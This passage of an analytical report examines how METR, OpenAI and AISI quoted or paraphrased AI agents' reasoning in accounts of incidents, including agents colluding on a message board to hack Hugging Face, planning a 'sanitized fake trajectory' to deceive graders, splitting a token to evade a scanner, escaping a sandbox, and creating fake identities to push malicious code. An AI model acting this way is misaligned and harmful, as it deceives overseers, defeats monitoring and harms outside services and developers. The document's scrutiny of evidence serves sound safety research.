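| Paraphrased | 47 |
| Mixed | 1 |
| Total | 87 |

That makes 39 raw passages. The count is higher than thirty probably because METR and OpenAI counted several excerpts from one agent as a single snippet. For example, one agent's deliberation over a missing file appears as three quotations because METR broke it up with narration. If all excerpts from one agent in one episode count as one, the number falls to about 33. METR does not define a snippet, so it is unclear whether the remaining three reflect another counting rule or a small overrun that OpenAI allowed. The difference is too small to matter for secrecy, since all 39 passages total about 800 words and the longest is about fifty.

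The five raw passages without quotation marks are more likely to mislead. They appear as separate blocks of text, and one of them is "BOOM! It works." from the agent that had just made Hugging Face's server disclose a file. Readers can tell that these passages are raw from the clipped grammar and lack of braces, but only if they know the report's notation. The edition on Redwood's website also drops the quotation marks from the "OH MY GOD!" passage, though a label there identifies it as raw. Counting quotation marks therefore gives different totals for the two editions.

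The 87 published passages are also fewer than the 100-plus raw snippets in the private report. This suggests that some snippets were cut, not just reworded, though the two sets may have been counted differently and the drafts changed a lot in between.

### What OpenAI removed "for IP"

The limit on snippets was one of several restrictions that METR attributes to intellectual property. The others removed particular facts, wherever they appeared.

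| Subject | What is missing | What METR printed instead |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' budgets | How much an agent could still spend on its task | "[small budget]", "[large budget]" and similar labels |
| Agents' names | Part of some names | PHASEONE[big], GSTX[big], EARLY[big] |
| Size of the runs | Some figures on transcript length and on the experiments | "extremely long", "at least tens of thousands" |
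| Container resets | How often they happened, how they worked and how agents studied them | A general account and a chart without absolute counts |
| METR's own methods | How it estimated the length of resets and adjusted its timestamps for them | The resulting estimates |
| The internal research model | Some context about its training and use | A bracketed note |

The stated reason explains the redaction of budgets fairly well. The labels hide the figures but still let readers compare budgets. Readers can see why the agent that started the message board handed its work to PHASEONE[big], which had the same task and, according to the investigators' short summary, "a larger budget". METR does not say what "[big]" replaced, but it was probably a budget figure that the agent had put in its name. The labels do hide how much an agent gave up when it volunteered to end its run early. However, a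 rival can still work out the rough scale of the budgets, because METR says elsewhere that the transcripts are often many millions of tokens long and that many agents ran for several days.

The removal about the internal model best fits a motive of secrecy, because it concerns training methods. One reader of the METR report guessed that protecting secrets about this model was OpenAI's main motive throughout. Yet in its own report, published the same day, OpenAI disclosed that the internal research agents "had been trained during the window" when an unintended message board and internet access were available. This helps explain why they were so quick to build another board. The disclosure reveals when the model was trained but hardly anything about how, so it is consistent with keeping the methods secret. It does show that OpenAI could publish a fact about training that the public needed without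 the details a rival would want.

The redactions about container resets are the hardest to justify as intellectual property. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated software environment. The container sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, as did the agent's memory. A rival might learn something from these details about how OpenAI keeps long runs going. But OpenAI's report describes the container system, the package repository and the flaws that agents exploited in considerable detail, so it was not generally treating its research infrastructure as secret. Security would be a more convincing reason, though "IP" would then be the wrong label. Some agents tried to trigger resets to erase evidence from their transcripts, and instructions for doing so could help later agents do the same.

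METR says the details missing from its account of the agents' reset project don't matter for understanding the incident, and that seems right. A related redaction in the appendix matters more. Resets erased parts of the transcripts, and METR calculated that the missing activity amounted to 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the board. METR then says that this is too high and that the true loss was around 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons. A separate check, which traced 100 messages, gave a similar picture, so the lower figure is probably about right. Still, readers have to take on trust a correction that halves the estimate, even though it concerns the quality of the evidence rather than OpenAI's products.

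METR does not use the IP label for everything it withholds. It withheld some of OpenAI's search terms because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected to the incident, and it says so. Stating that reason separately makes the IP label a little more informative where it appears.

### Messages and thoughts

The limit of thirty applied only to reasoning. METR also reproduces about forty of the agents' messages to one another, many of them in full, and puts none of them in braces. The messages are often much more technical than the reasoning. In one, an agent asks another for details of a software flaw and identifies the exact version of the code. The only visible sign of OpenAI's concern in that message is that "[large budget]" replaces a figure.

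The raw reasoning contains the same kind of substitution, as in "They have [large remaining budget]", so the limit mainly adds protection for the wording. This is consistent with OpenAI's practice of hiding raw reasoning from its customers, but it doesn't reflect how sensitive the material is, because a message containing a working technique is more dangerous than an agent's doubts about whether to use it.

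Despite the freer treatment of messages, the copies were not all exact. A reader of the METR report noticed that one message has "ARV0" with a zero in the text but with the letter O in a figure. METR also had to piece together a longer message from two fragments and is not confident that it did so correctly.

In that longer message, one agent presses another, KAM1196A, to keep its promise to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. A report that quoted only messages could show this pressure and the argument used, but not how KAM1196A reached its decision. Its reasoning, which is among the raw passages, shows it hesitating over an "irreversible" step, noting that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, and then deciding that fairness to the others required it to go ahead.

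## How other safety reports present model reasoning

On 26 August, the day METR's report came out, OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying blog post about the same events. The technical report does not quote the agents' reasoning. The blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes fifteen passages of it, so secrecy alone can't explain why the technical report has none.

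Other safety reports vary about as much as incident reports in how they present a model's reasoning. How much reasoning a report prints seems to depend mainly on its purpose, but whether it marks paraphrases seems to depend more on who wrote it.

### No quotations in 37 pages

OpenAI's technical report quotes one real message between agents and one task instruction from the agents' runs. It also includes a message that OpenAI made up as an illustration. The report describes the agents' reasoning only in unmarked narration, with verbs such as "reasoned", "realized" and "inferred".

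OpenAI's account of 12 May shows how this affects the evidence. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. According to OpenAI, it "reasoned that another agent in a different environment may have access to the file" and left a note in the package repository. That note became the first post on the agents' message board. The blog post prints a line of reasoning from the same episode, so readers can compare the two. The last row of the table is an invented example of how that line would appear in METR's notation.

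| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Unmarked narration | The agent "realized that it could potentially communicate with other agents" by leaving a note |
| Raw reasoning | "Could communicate by uploading note 'anyone found softtrace?' but likely no." |
| Marked paraphrase | {I could upload a note asking whether anyone has found the file, but <it probably won't work>.} |

The narration makes the idea sound like a discovery, but in the raw line the agent half dismisses it as a long shot. "But likely no" is also ambiguous, since the agent may have thought that nobody would answer, that nobody had the file, or that it probably shouldn't bother. A marked paraphrase would keep the doubt and show which words were a guess.

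It would also tie the claim to one passage. Nothing in the published line matches OpenAI's sentence about "a different environment", and readers can't tell where it came from. This matters a little because the message board began with this episode, and an agent trying something it expects to fail is less alarming than one that sets out to recruit others.

In the technical report, OpenAI replaces the name of the missing file in the agent's message with "[filename]". The other document, published the same day, includes the word "Softtrace", which may be all or part of that name. If so, OpenAI published text that it redacted in the technical report.

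### Reasoning as statistics

The technical report also draws statistics from reasoning, which METR's report mostly does not do. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past runs and plotted how often agents probed their surroundings without permission over part of a training run. Another chart shows that unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant overall, while more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

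Counts can show how common a behavior was, which a handful of quotations can't, but readers also need to know what the reviewers counted. In the invented server run, one reviewer might record a knowing violation because the agent wrote that it "was told tmp only". Another might record an honest mistake because the agent also wrote that the deletion "should be fine". A few real examples of both knowing violations and honest mistakes would show how OpenAI handled such cases in its reviews. The closest OpenAI comes to giving such an example is the message it made up, in which an agent hides a request for test answers in a web address. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, considered that invented message among the most specific details in the document.

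Some of OpenAI's most important claims about motive have the same weakness. OpenAI reports that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders, and that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. METR's report supports the first claim by quoting the plan for a "sanitized fake trajectory". The second claim is harder to support with a quotation because it concerns something OpenAI mostly didn't find, but OpenAI could still have explained what it looked for.

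### Fifteen quotations in a blog post

The blog post's fifteen passages total about 210 words, roughly a quarter of the length of the raw reasoning in METR's report. OpenAI labels each passage as chain of thought and labels the agents' messages separately.

One passage gives some of the reasoning missing from the technical report's account of 26 June. In it, an agent finds that the shared read-only account has much more access than it should: "Holy shit reader is ADMIN? We can read config/users!" OpenAI evidently didn't consider that line too sensitive to publish.

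Two other passages that OpenAI quotes come from agents that stayed out of the attack. One ends "clearly unethical. We won't." METR only paraphrases its one outright refusal, so only OpenAI shows a refusal in an agent's own words, though refusals are also the passages OpenAI would most like people to read.

OpenAI chose the 12 May line and one other passage from training runs. METR's terms excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training, so these two passages appear to be the only raw reasoning on that question that either organization published with the August reports.

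### The narration between the quotations

OpenAI introduces and connects its quotations with narration, and in several places the two don't quite match.

| OpenAI's narration | The agent's words | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in training questioned whether its actions were allowed "before executing them" | "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." | The agent had already taken the package, though perhaps not yet submitted it |
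| An agent "forgot its initial qualms" | "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" | The agent may have remembered them and taken the message as permission |
| "The collective group respected the agent's tactical command" | "Need respect JAN hold. ... We can wait" | The claim is about a group, but the words come from one agent |

In the second row, which is the most important, an agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems when it wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. If the agent forgot its objection, OpenAI needs to train models to keep track of their limits over long tasks. If it accepted the other agent's message as authorization, OpenAI needs to teach it whose permission counts. OpenAI plans to do both kinds of training, so it may not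 matter much here which explanation is right. But OpenAI printed only the beginning and end of those few minutes, and the reasoning in between would probably show why the agent went ahead.

Readers also depend on OpenAI's narration to learn what each agent did. One of the agents that OpenAI describes as walking away wrote, "We should not." The agent that joined the attack had begun with the same three words, so those two quotations alone don't show which agent took part.

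Another passage includes a timestamp, which allows a rare independent check. In it, an agent celebrates running a command on a Hugging Face server "at 17:24:54". The technical report dates the first such command to 16:07 that day, 78 minutes earlier. Unless the agent's clock was wrong, the passage describes a later success. OpenAI doesn't claim that it describes the first, but the passage appears in a timeline under the heading for code execution on Hugging Face, where readers will naturally assume that it does.

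Two of the fifteen passages contain a total of five cuts, which OpenAI doesn't explain. In one, an agent considers whether the attack is within scope: "potentially outside intended scope. ... This is arguably unauthorized. ... external service unrelated." The passage ends with "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." The cuts may have removed only repetition or technical detail, or they may have removed the agent's arguments for going ahead, which readers would particularly want to see here.

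The post has two smaller flaws. OpenAI uses the same quotation, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", to support two different points. The second time, it is supporting a claim that there are "many references" to a swarm, so a new example would have been more convincing. OpenAI also repeats the made-up web address from the technical report and labels it "URL created by agent". It calls the example hypothetical in the sentence above the label, but someone skimming for evidence could easily miss that.

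### The missing prompt

Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt its researchers gave the agents and did not respond when Fortune asked about this. One agent wrote that "the system/user asks exploit target, not external HF". Without the prompt, it is hard to tell whether the agent was accurately summarizing a written rule, which would make the attack a clear case of disobedience, or interpreting a vague request, which would make the attack partly a result of unclear instructions.

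The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, was more helpful when it reported an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, doesn't reproduce the prompt either, but it describes two of the prompt's faults, which readers can take into account when they judge what an agent was thinking. AISI had not specifically prohibited the agents from exploiting their internet access or manipulating people, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules.

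### Motive without the words

OpenAI had already used narration in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about an internal model built to work alone for long periods. It published the post on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The post covers problems that OpenAI found while its staff were using the model and that led it to suspend that use for a time.

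In one case OpenAI describes, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI writes that the model was explicit, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. If so, OpenAI could have quoted the comments, which the user had already read, to support its claim about motive without revealing raw reasoning.

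In another case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then made the public submission. OpenAI writes that the model "followed the latter instructions", but doesn't explain whether it had lost track of the Slack rule or knew that it was breaking it. Both are plausible. OpenAI mentions in the same post that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, but an hour spent breaking out of a sandbox suggests that the model knew something was in its way. Quoting a line or two of its reasoning from that hour might have shown which explanation was right.

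### AISI's summarized reasoning

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had set agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with open internet access, and ran it 122 times using seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to vouch for it.

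AISI's post narrates the agent's thinking much as OpenAI does. For example, when someone challenged the code, the agent "considered adopting a fresh identity to continue". AISI's technical report goes further by showing a line of the agent's reasoning beside its public comments, in a diagram that Willison (2026) describes in *Incident Report*. The line, labelled "MODEL REASONING (SUMMARISED)", reads "I'll time it to post a few minutes after my rebuttal". The agent wanted a comment from its second fake account to look independent.

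The label is useful because the line is in the first person and could be mistaken for a quotation. But readers can't tell from it who wrote the summary. AISI's staff may have shortened the raw reasoning themselves, or Anthropic may have given them only a summary, as it does its paying customers. AISI may well have had the raw text, since it had special access that let it turn off some of the model's safety filters.

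Whether quoted reasoning is raw or a summary matters most for the question AISI found hardest, which was whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a line from AISI's technical report in which the agent seems to work this out: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". According to iTnews, the agent nevertheless appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI describes the evidence as mixed. If the quoted line is a summary rather than raw reasoning, a second model may have chosen the cautious "seems more likely", so those words are weaker evidence of how sure the agent was.

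iTnews presents the line as something the agent "noted in reasoning traces", with no mention of summarizing. It may have been right to do so, since the label in the diagram applies to a different line. But the example points to a weakness in labels. A label sits outside the text, so a journalist who copies the sentence can easily leave it behind. METR's curly braces are part of the sentence, and anyone who removes them has to do so deliberately.

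AISI's way of hiding names works well because readers can follow who deceived whom without learning anyone's identity. AISI's diagram uses the labels AGENT_GITHUB_A and AGENT_GITHUB_B for the agent's two fake accounts, and PERSON_C for a real user who warned others about the code. Readers may have more trouble checking AISI's description against the original comments, because AISI worked with GitHub to remove the agent's content. Removing it was probably right, since some of it was malicious, but it makes AISI's own record more important.

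### Document, author or developer

The table compares the accounts on the same five questions. It includes METR's report for comparison, and two cases in which outsiders could not read any reasoning. One is Hugging Face's account of the attack, published on 29 July, which Forlini found more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. In the other, Google said nothing publicly about intrusions by one of its models, as Willison (2026) noted in September.

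| Account | Who held the raw reasoning | Verbatim reasoning | How it marks changes | Reason for omissions | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, technical report | OpenAI | None | No marks on narrated reasoning | None given | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, August blog post | OpenAI | 15 passages | Three dots for cuts | None given | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July post | OpenAI | None | No marks | None given | OpenAI |
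| AISI, post and technical report | Unclear | Unclear; at least one line is a summary | A label for summarized reasoning; placeholders for names | None in the post | AISI, as far as its post shows |
| Hugging Face, account of the attack | OpenAI | None | Not applicable | It had only its own systems' records | Hugging Face |
| Google, no public report | Google | None | Not applicable | No harm, and the model stopped | Google |
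| METR and Redwood | OpenAI, which showed the investigators about 1,300 transcripts | 39 passages | Braces, brackets and notes | Mostly "IP" | METR, except for OpenAI's redactions |

OpenAI's technical report has no quotations and its blog post has fifteen, which is the best evidence that the kind of document matters. The technical report is structured like a security post-mortem, covering the systems affected, the flaws exploited and the repairs. The blog post spends much more of its length explaining why the agents behaved as they did, and quotations help with that. Lawyers may also have influenced the difference. OpenAI names outside counsel among its key partners in the response, and the technical report is slightly more guarded in other ways. For example, it says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says "should have".

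AISI did the reverse, putting its reasoning excerpts in the technical report and only narrating in the post, so the difference isn't simply one between technical and popular writing. OpenAI has also quoted reasoning more fully in documents meant to show it. It printed whole chains of thought when it launched o1 in 2024. In September 2025, it and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. The study included raw snippets with very odd vocabulary, such as "watchers" for whoever might be overseeing the model. A tidy paraphrase would have removed that vocabulary, one of the more striking things about the reasoning.

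Who wrote the report seems to matter more for whether paraphrases are marked. METR and AISI both tell readers when they have reworded reasoning, at least in their main technical documents. OpenAI marks no paraphrases in its three documents and either quotes its models or narrates their reasoning. Two outside organizations are a small sample, but a plausible reason for the difference is that outsiders know readers will ask what they saw and what the developer let them print, so they have to account for the wording. A developer writing about its own model may not notice that its narration is a paraphrase.

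It is harder to say how much a report's presentation of reasoning depends on the developer. All three developer documents in the table are from OpenAI, and they differ too much to amount to a company policy.

Google's case shows that developers can differ over whether to publish anything. Willison reports that Google didn't think the intrusions warranted disclosure because its model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the target company was real. The second reason depends on what the model was thinking. A model might stop because it realized that the target was real, because it had found what it wanted, or because it got stuck, and all three could look the same in the victim's logs. Google's second reason is therefore its own account of the model's reasoning, not marked as such, and without a report nobody outside Google can compare it with the reasoning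 itself.

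## What a verbatim excerpt can and cannot prove

If Google had published the sentence in which its model decided to stop, readers could have compared it with Google's account. But an exact quotation shows only that a model wrote certain words, provided the record is sound. Reports usually quote reasoning to support a larger claim, and each such claim in the table needs further evidence.

| Claim | In the invented server run | Evidence it needs |
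|---|---|---|
| The model wrote these words | The agent wrote "I was told tmp only" | The original log, and some assurance that nobody altered it |
| The words mean what the report says | The agent understood that the backups were off limits | The surrounding text, including the agent's instructions |
| The reasoning led to the behavior | The agent deleted the file because it thought nobody needed it | Reruns in which that belief is removed or changed |
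| The reasoning is typical | Agents like this one often break rules knowingly | A count over a random sample, with the counting rule stated |

A careless report can go from the top row to the bottom in a single sentence, such as "Our agents knowingly break rules ('I was told tmp only')."

### Whether the agent wrote it

There is good evidence for the wording of the reasoning in the Hugging Face case. METR worked from raw text that OpenAI attested was unredacted, and a search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to manipulate its own chain of thought to fool the scorer.

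The actions recorded beside the reasoning are less reliable. METR's automated search found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. That is probably an underestimate, because the search missed several known cases, including falsifications by the agent that had started the main message board.

A falsified tool call leaves the reasoning intact but can change how a reader understands it. Suppose the agent on the invented server had falsified step 2, so the record showed it deleting a temporary file. Its line about the backups would then look like an idea it had considered and dropped. METR doubts that anything this serious happened, because it would expect to see intermediate cases between the small tests it found and tampering that left no trace. That seems right, especially since the agents usually shared their discoveries on the board, though METR did not search the board thoroughly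 for announcements of such tampering.

Some reasoning is also missing from the record. One agent lost part of its memory and its transcript in a container reset, then found its own messages on the board and wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. So if a thought isn't in the record, that doesn't prove the agent never wrote it.

Readers also need to know which agent wrote a passage. The diagram that opens METR's report uses three quotations to show an agent finding the board and joining the attack. According to the caption, they come from three different agents and illustrate a typical path, so the diagram doesn't show that any one agent had all three thoughts. METR doesn't usually say which model wrote a quotation, either. It reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. At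 that rate, perhaps two of the 39 raw passages came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers can't tell which ones.

### Exact words, wrong meaning

The word "PHASEONE" appears in both the agents' messages and their reasoning. The investigators thought it was a phase in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. Before then, they could have accurately quoted a passage containing the word and still explained it wrongly, even with the surrounding text in front of them.

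The clipped style makes such mistakes more likely. One agent considered keeping a method off the message board for a while "to avoid swarm and service patch". METR lists this among its strongest examples of an agent trying to avoid human attention, because people would have to write the patch. It also notes that nobody was likely to patch the software soon enough to affect this agent, and suggests that the phrase may refer loosely to other human responses. The agent may also have worried that other agents would rush in, given the word "swarm". One of the investigation's seven questions was whether agents tried to conceal their actions, and in this case the answer depends on how a couple of words are read.

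Even a clear passage shows only what the agent believed. As other agents began posting on the board, the agent that had started it concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time. METR thinks it had failed to understand its own role in inspiring them. Even an agent at the center of an incident can be wrong about how it began, so a report should not use the agent's reasoning as a history of what happened.

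Readers can also read too much into humanlike language. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) criticize research on scheming for describing models as if they had human beliefs and desires, and compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that because a model can play many roles, its words in one role may reveal as little about it as an actor's lines reveal about the actor. On this view, "OH MY GOD!" shows that the model produced the words of an excited person, but not whether it had anything like excitement.

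The same paper sets a stricter test for deception, under which an agent must mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. A false statement alone can't show that, since the agent might be mistaken. But the agent that planned a "sanitized fake trajectory" also wrote what the fake would leave out, so the excerpt contains both the accurate picture and the plan to mislead. Few other kinds of evidence could show both so directly.

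### Reasons written down and reasons acted on

Even when the meaning is clear, the stated reason may not be what produced the behavior. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influence later ones:

1. They had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, solve grade-school math problems, and split the reasoning into sentences.
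2. They chose a later sentence, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the later sentence again. They turned off the randomness in the model's output, so any change came from the deletion.
3. They showed 80 people the reasoning and four of the earlier sentences, and asked which one's removal had changed the later sentence. Each person answered 50 such questions.

People chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Those who already knew about reasoning text did no better than the rest, and taking longer over a question didn't help. Agreement was not much of a guide either. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which no whole number of 25 questions would produce.)

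One example shows why the task was so hard. The problem states that James runs sprints of 60 meters, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance instead.

That example also suggests the result is less damning than it looks. Deleting the sentence about the distance probably changed nothing because the model could still read the distance in the problem. Deleting the filler changed how the next sentence began, but the model may well have reached the same solution. The experiment measures effects on the next sentence, not on the decision that a reader of an incident report wants explained. It also covers only easy math and two models. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that anyone can pick out the decisive sentence by reading, even if several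 investigators agree on it.

Other experiments have tested whether a model's reasoning mentions a known influence on its answer. In the best-known design, which Chen and colleagues used in 2025, researchers give a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Summerfield and colleagues report that the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases, but later in the same paper they say it failed to mention the hint in 20–30% of cases. The first version fits better with their view that the result is evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but in either version the models left out a real influence fairly often.

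The reasoning in these experiments omits a cause rather than inventing one. The experiments therefore weaken conclusions drawn from what a model didn't write more than conclusions drawn from quotations. METR found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but only rarely about evading humans. The second finding is weaker because it rests mostly on what the agents didn't write, and METR says that its searches could have missed much clearer examples.

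Training can make an omission from a model's reasoning even less informative. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models apparently learned to leave their intentions out of it. OpenAI says it tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, which makes the reasoning in this incident somewhat more trustworthy.

There is also a good argument that reasoning is more informative in a long attack than in a multiple-choice test. In a test, a model can use a hint without mentioning it, but an agent that works for days probably has to write down much of its plan because it relies on that text to continue. Its reasoning can then be checked against what it does next.

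METR describes a case that passes this check. An agent had found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It wondered whether this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), decided to "ask consent" from the other agents, and then posted a request for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first wrote "Clear VETO, do not email" and seems to have obeyed. The reasoning predicted the agent's next action, which is decent evidence that the two were connected. It doesn't prove that the veto stopped the agent, which already had doubts and might have dropped the idea anyway.

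In another case, an agent was deciding whether to try a trick on the scorer that might ruin its own task. It put the risk at ">10%" and then, after a cut in the quotation, at "maybe >20%". It decided against the trick and deleted the script it had prepared. The action matches the reasoning, but a risk estimate that doubles within a few lines was probably not a careful calculation. The excerpt supports the claim that the agent gave up because the trick seemed too risky, but it gives little support to any claim that depends on the numbers.

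Excerpts are hardest to interpret when an agent gives several reasons at once. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Readers can't tell from the quotation which reason mattered more. If the main cause was the impossible task, OpenAI could prevent much of this behavior by removing broken tasks, but if it was the example of other agents, OpenAI would need to change how agents respond to one another.

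METR could have checked whether agents with solvable tasks joined the attack less often, which might have helped show why agents joined. The comparison would be imperfect, since many of the agents on the board were there because their tasks were impossible. A better test would be to restore an agent to the moment before it joined, remove every sign that others were taking part, and see how often it still went ahead. The investigators could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. In principle, someone could still do it for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

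### How the quotations surfaced

The AI agents that picked out most passages for METR's investigators, which METR calls analysis agents, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. For much of the work, the process was roughly this:

1. The investigators specified a behavior to look for, such as deceiving humans.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections and listed the most relevant or interesting entries, each with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5.
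3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, then wrote up the most noteworthy.
4. The investigators read some of these write-ups and looked up selected passages.

They ran twelve such searches over the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to use much of the analysis for several of them. They also read some randomly chosen sections and others that OpenAI's researchers recommended.

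This process favors striking passages. An agent that joined the attack after a dull line about checking a file would probably get a low rating, even if most agents joined that way. A human editor would have a similar bias, but METR gives three more reasons to be cautious about its analysis agents.

They made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed these errors only after some time and expects it missed others.

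The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behavior sound too concerning, since other agents on the board had approved the submission.

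Finally, the analysis agents may have been deceptive themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR worried that reading about agents colluding might make it more likely to collude. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught any.

Verbatim quotation lets readers judge an agent's own words instead of relying on a charitable summary, but it can't recover a passage that the analysis agents overlooked. METR suspects that the analysis agents' selection made the reasoning of the agents they studied look less deceptive than it was, and the coordination more impressive. If so, the published excerpts are more likely to understate dishonesty than to exaggerate it, and the passages that show hundreds of agents working smoothly together warrant a little more skepticism.

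### One agent or most of them

The ape language researchers had a similar problem with selection. When Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She seemed to have invented a compound word. But her trainers had a huge number of signs to choose from and did not work out how often an apt pair would turn up by chance. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realizing it.

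Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in research on AI scheming. Their main example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the circumstances of each example and say how often the behavior occurred. AISI reported how often the behavior occurred in its own incident report.

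METR counted the agents' motives by having an analysis agent review 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. It tagged every reason it found, and most agents had several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
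| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR prints many passages about helping peers and the "collective", and its summary names a general inclination to help peers as one of the reasons agents joined. But in the table, only 21 of the 100 agents have the corresponding tag. Someone who read only the quotations would probably guess a much higher number. The quotations and the table can be partly reconciled, because many of the quotations concern other projects on the board and an agent may not restate a general inclination each time it acts.

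METR did not have time to inspect the tags behind the count carefully and warns that they may contain errors. The agents were also not a random sample, and those that joined earlier or later may have had different reasons.

These problems weaken some conclusions more than others. Interest in the scorer would be a minority motive in this group only if at least 48 of the 97 tags were wrong, which seems unlikely. The analysis agent also judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%. Those figures are much less reliable, because METR thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If the investigators had read even 20 of the 100 cases themselves and found no errors, they could have been fairly confident that the error rate was below about 14%.

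Counts also depend heavily on how the behavior is defined. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Excerpts can show readers what the reviewers counted, and a few borderline cases would do this better than the most dramatic ones.

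### When one case is enough

Although anecdotes have been criticized as evidence, a single case can prove that something is possible. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which a model made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid it from its manager. The paper describes this example as an existence proof, not an attempt to estimate how often such behavior would occur in practice.

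Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal risks but argue that a behavior has to be repeatable before anyone can interpret it. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, so only a pattern would show cheating.

This is a strong objection to using one excerpt to describe a model's general tendencies, but a weaker one when the excerpt explains a particular event. If the tennis player had been heard muttering "that was in, but I need the point", nobody would need a second bad call to understand the first. Raw reasoning is sometimes almost that explicit, as when an agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Subject to the doubts about meaning and cause, that is good evidence that at least one agent recognized the limit. METR's broader claim that agents often recognized such limits needs more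 support, and the classifiers it ran for that purpose covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

Excerpts are most informative when readers also know how many similar cases exist. METR searched all of its transcripts, about 1,300, for agents that considered alerting humans to the hacking or cheating. The search returned ten results, of which only three to six were real examples, and none of those agents alerted anyone. METR prints passages from three, including one in which an agent that has found evidence of a serious breach writes, "We can notify? No user." Because METR gives the count, readers can see that these three passages may be half or more of all the examples found, and are less likely to take them as a sign that agents were often close to raising the alarm.

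## What changes when reasoning is paraphrased

Only one of those three passages is in an agent's own words. METR paraphrased the other two, including {Maybe I should report these exposed credentials? That's not my task}. The lines in the table are invented, but the agent could have written any of them, and a competent editor could have turned each one into that paraphrase.

| Possible original | What it would suggest |
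|---|---|
| "Report exposed creds? Not our task." | The agent hardly considered it |
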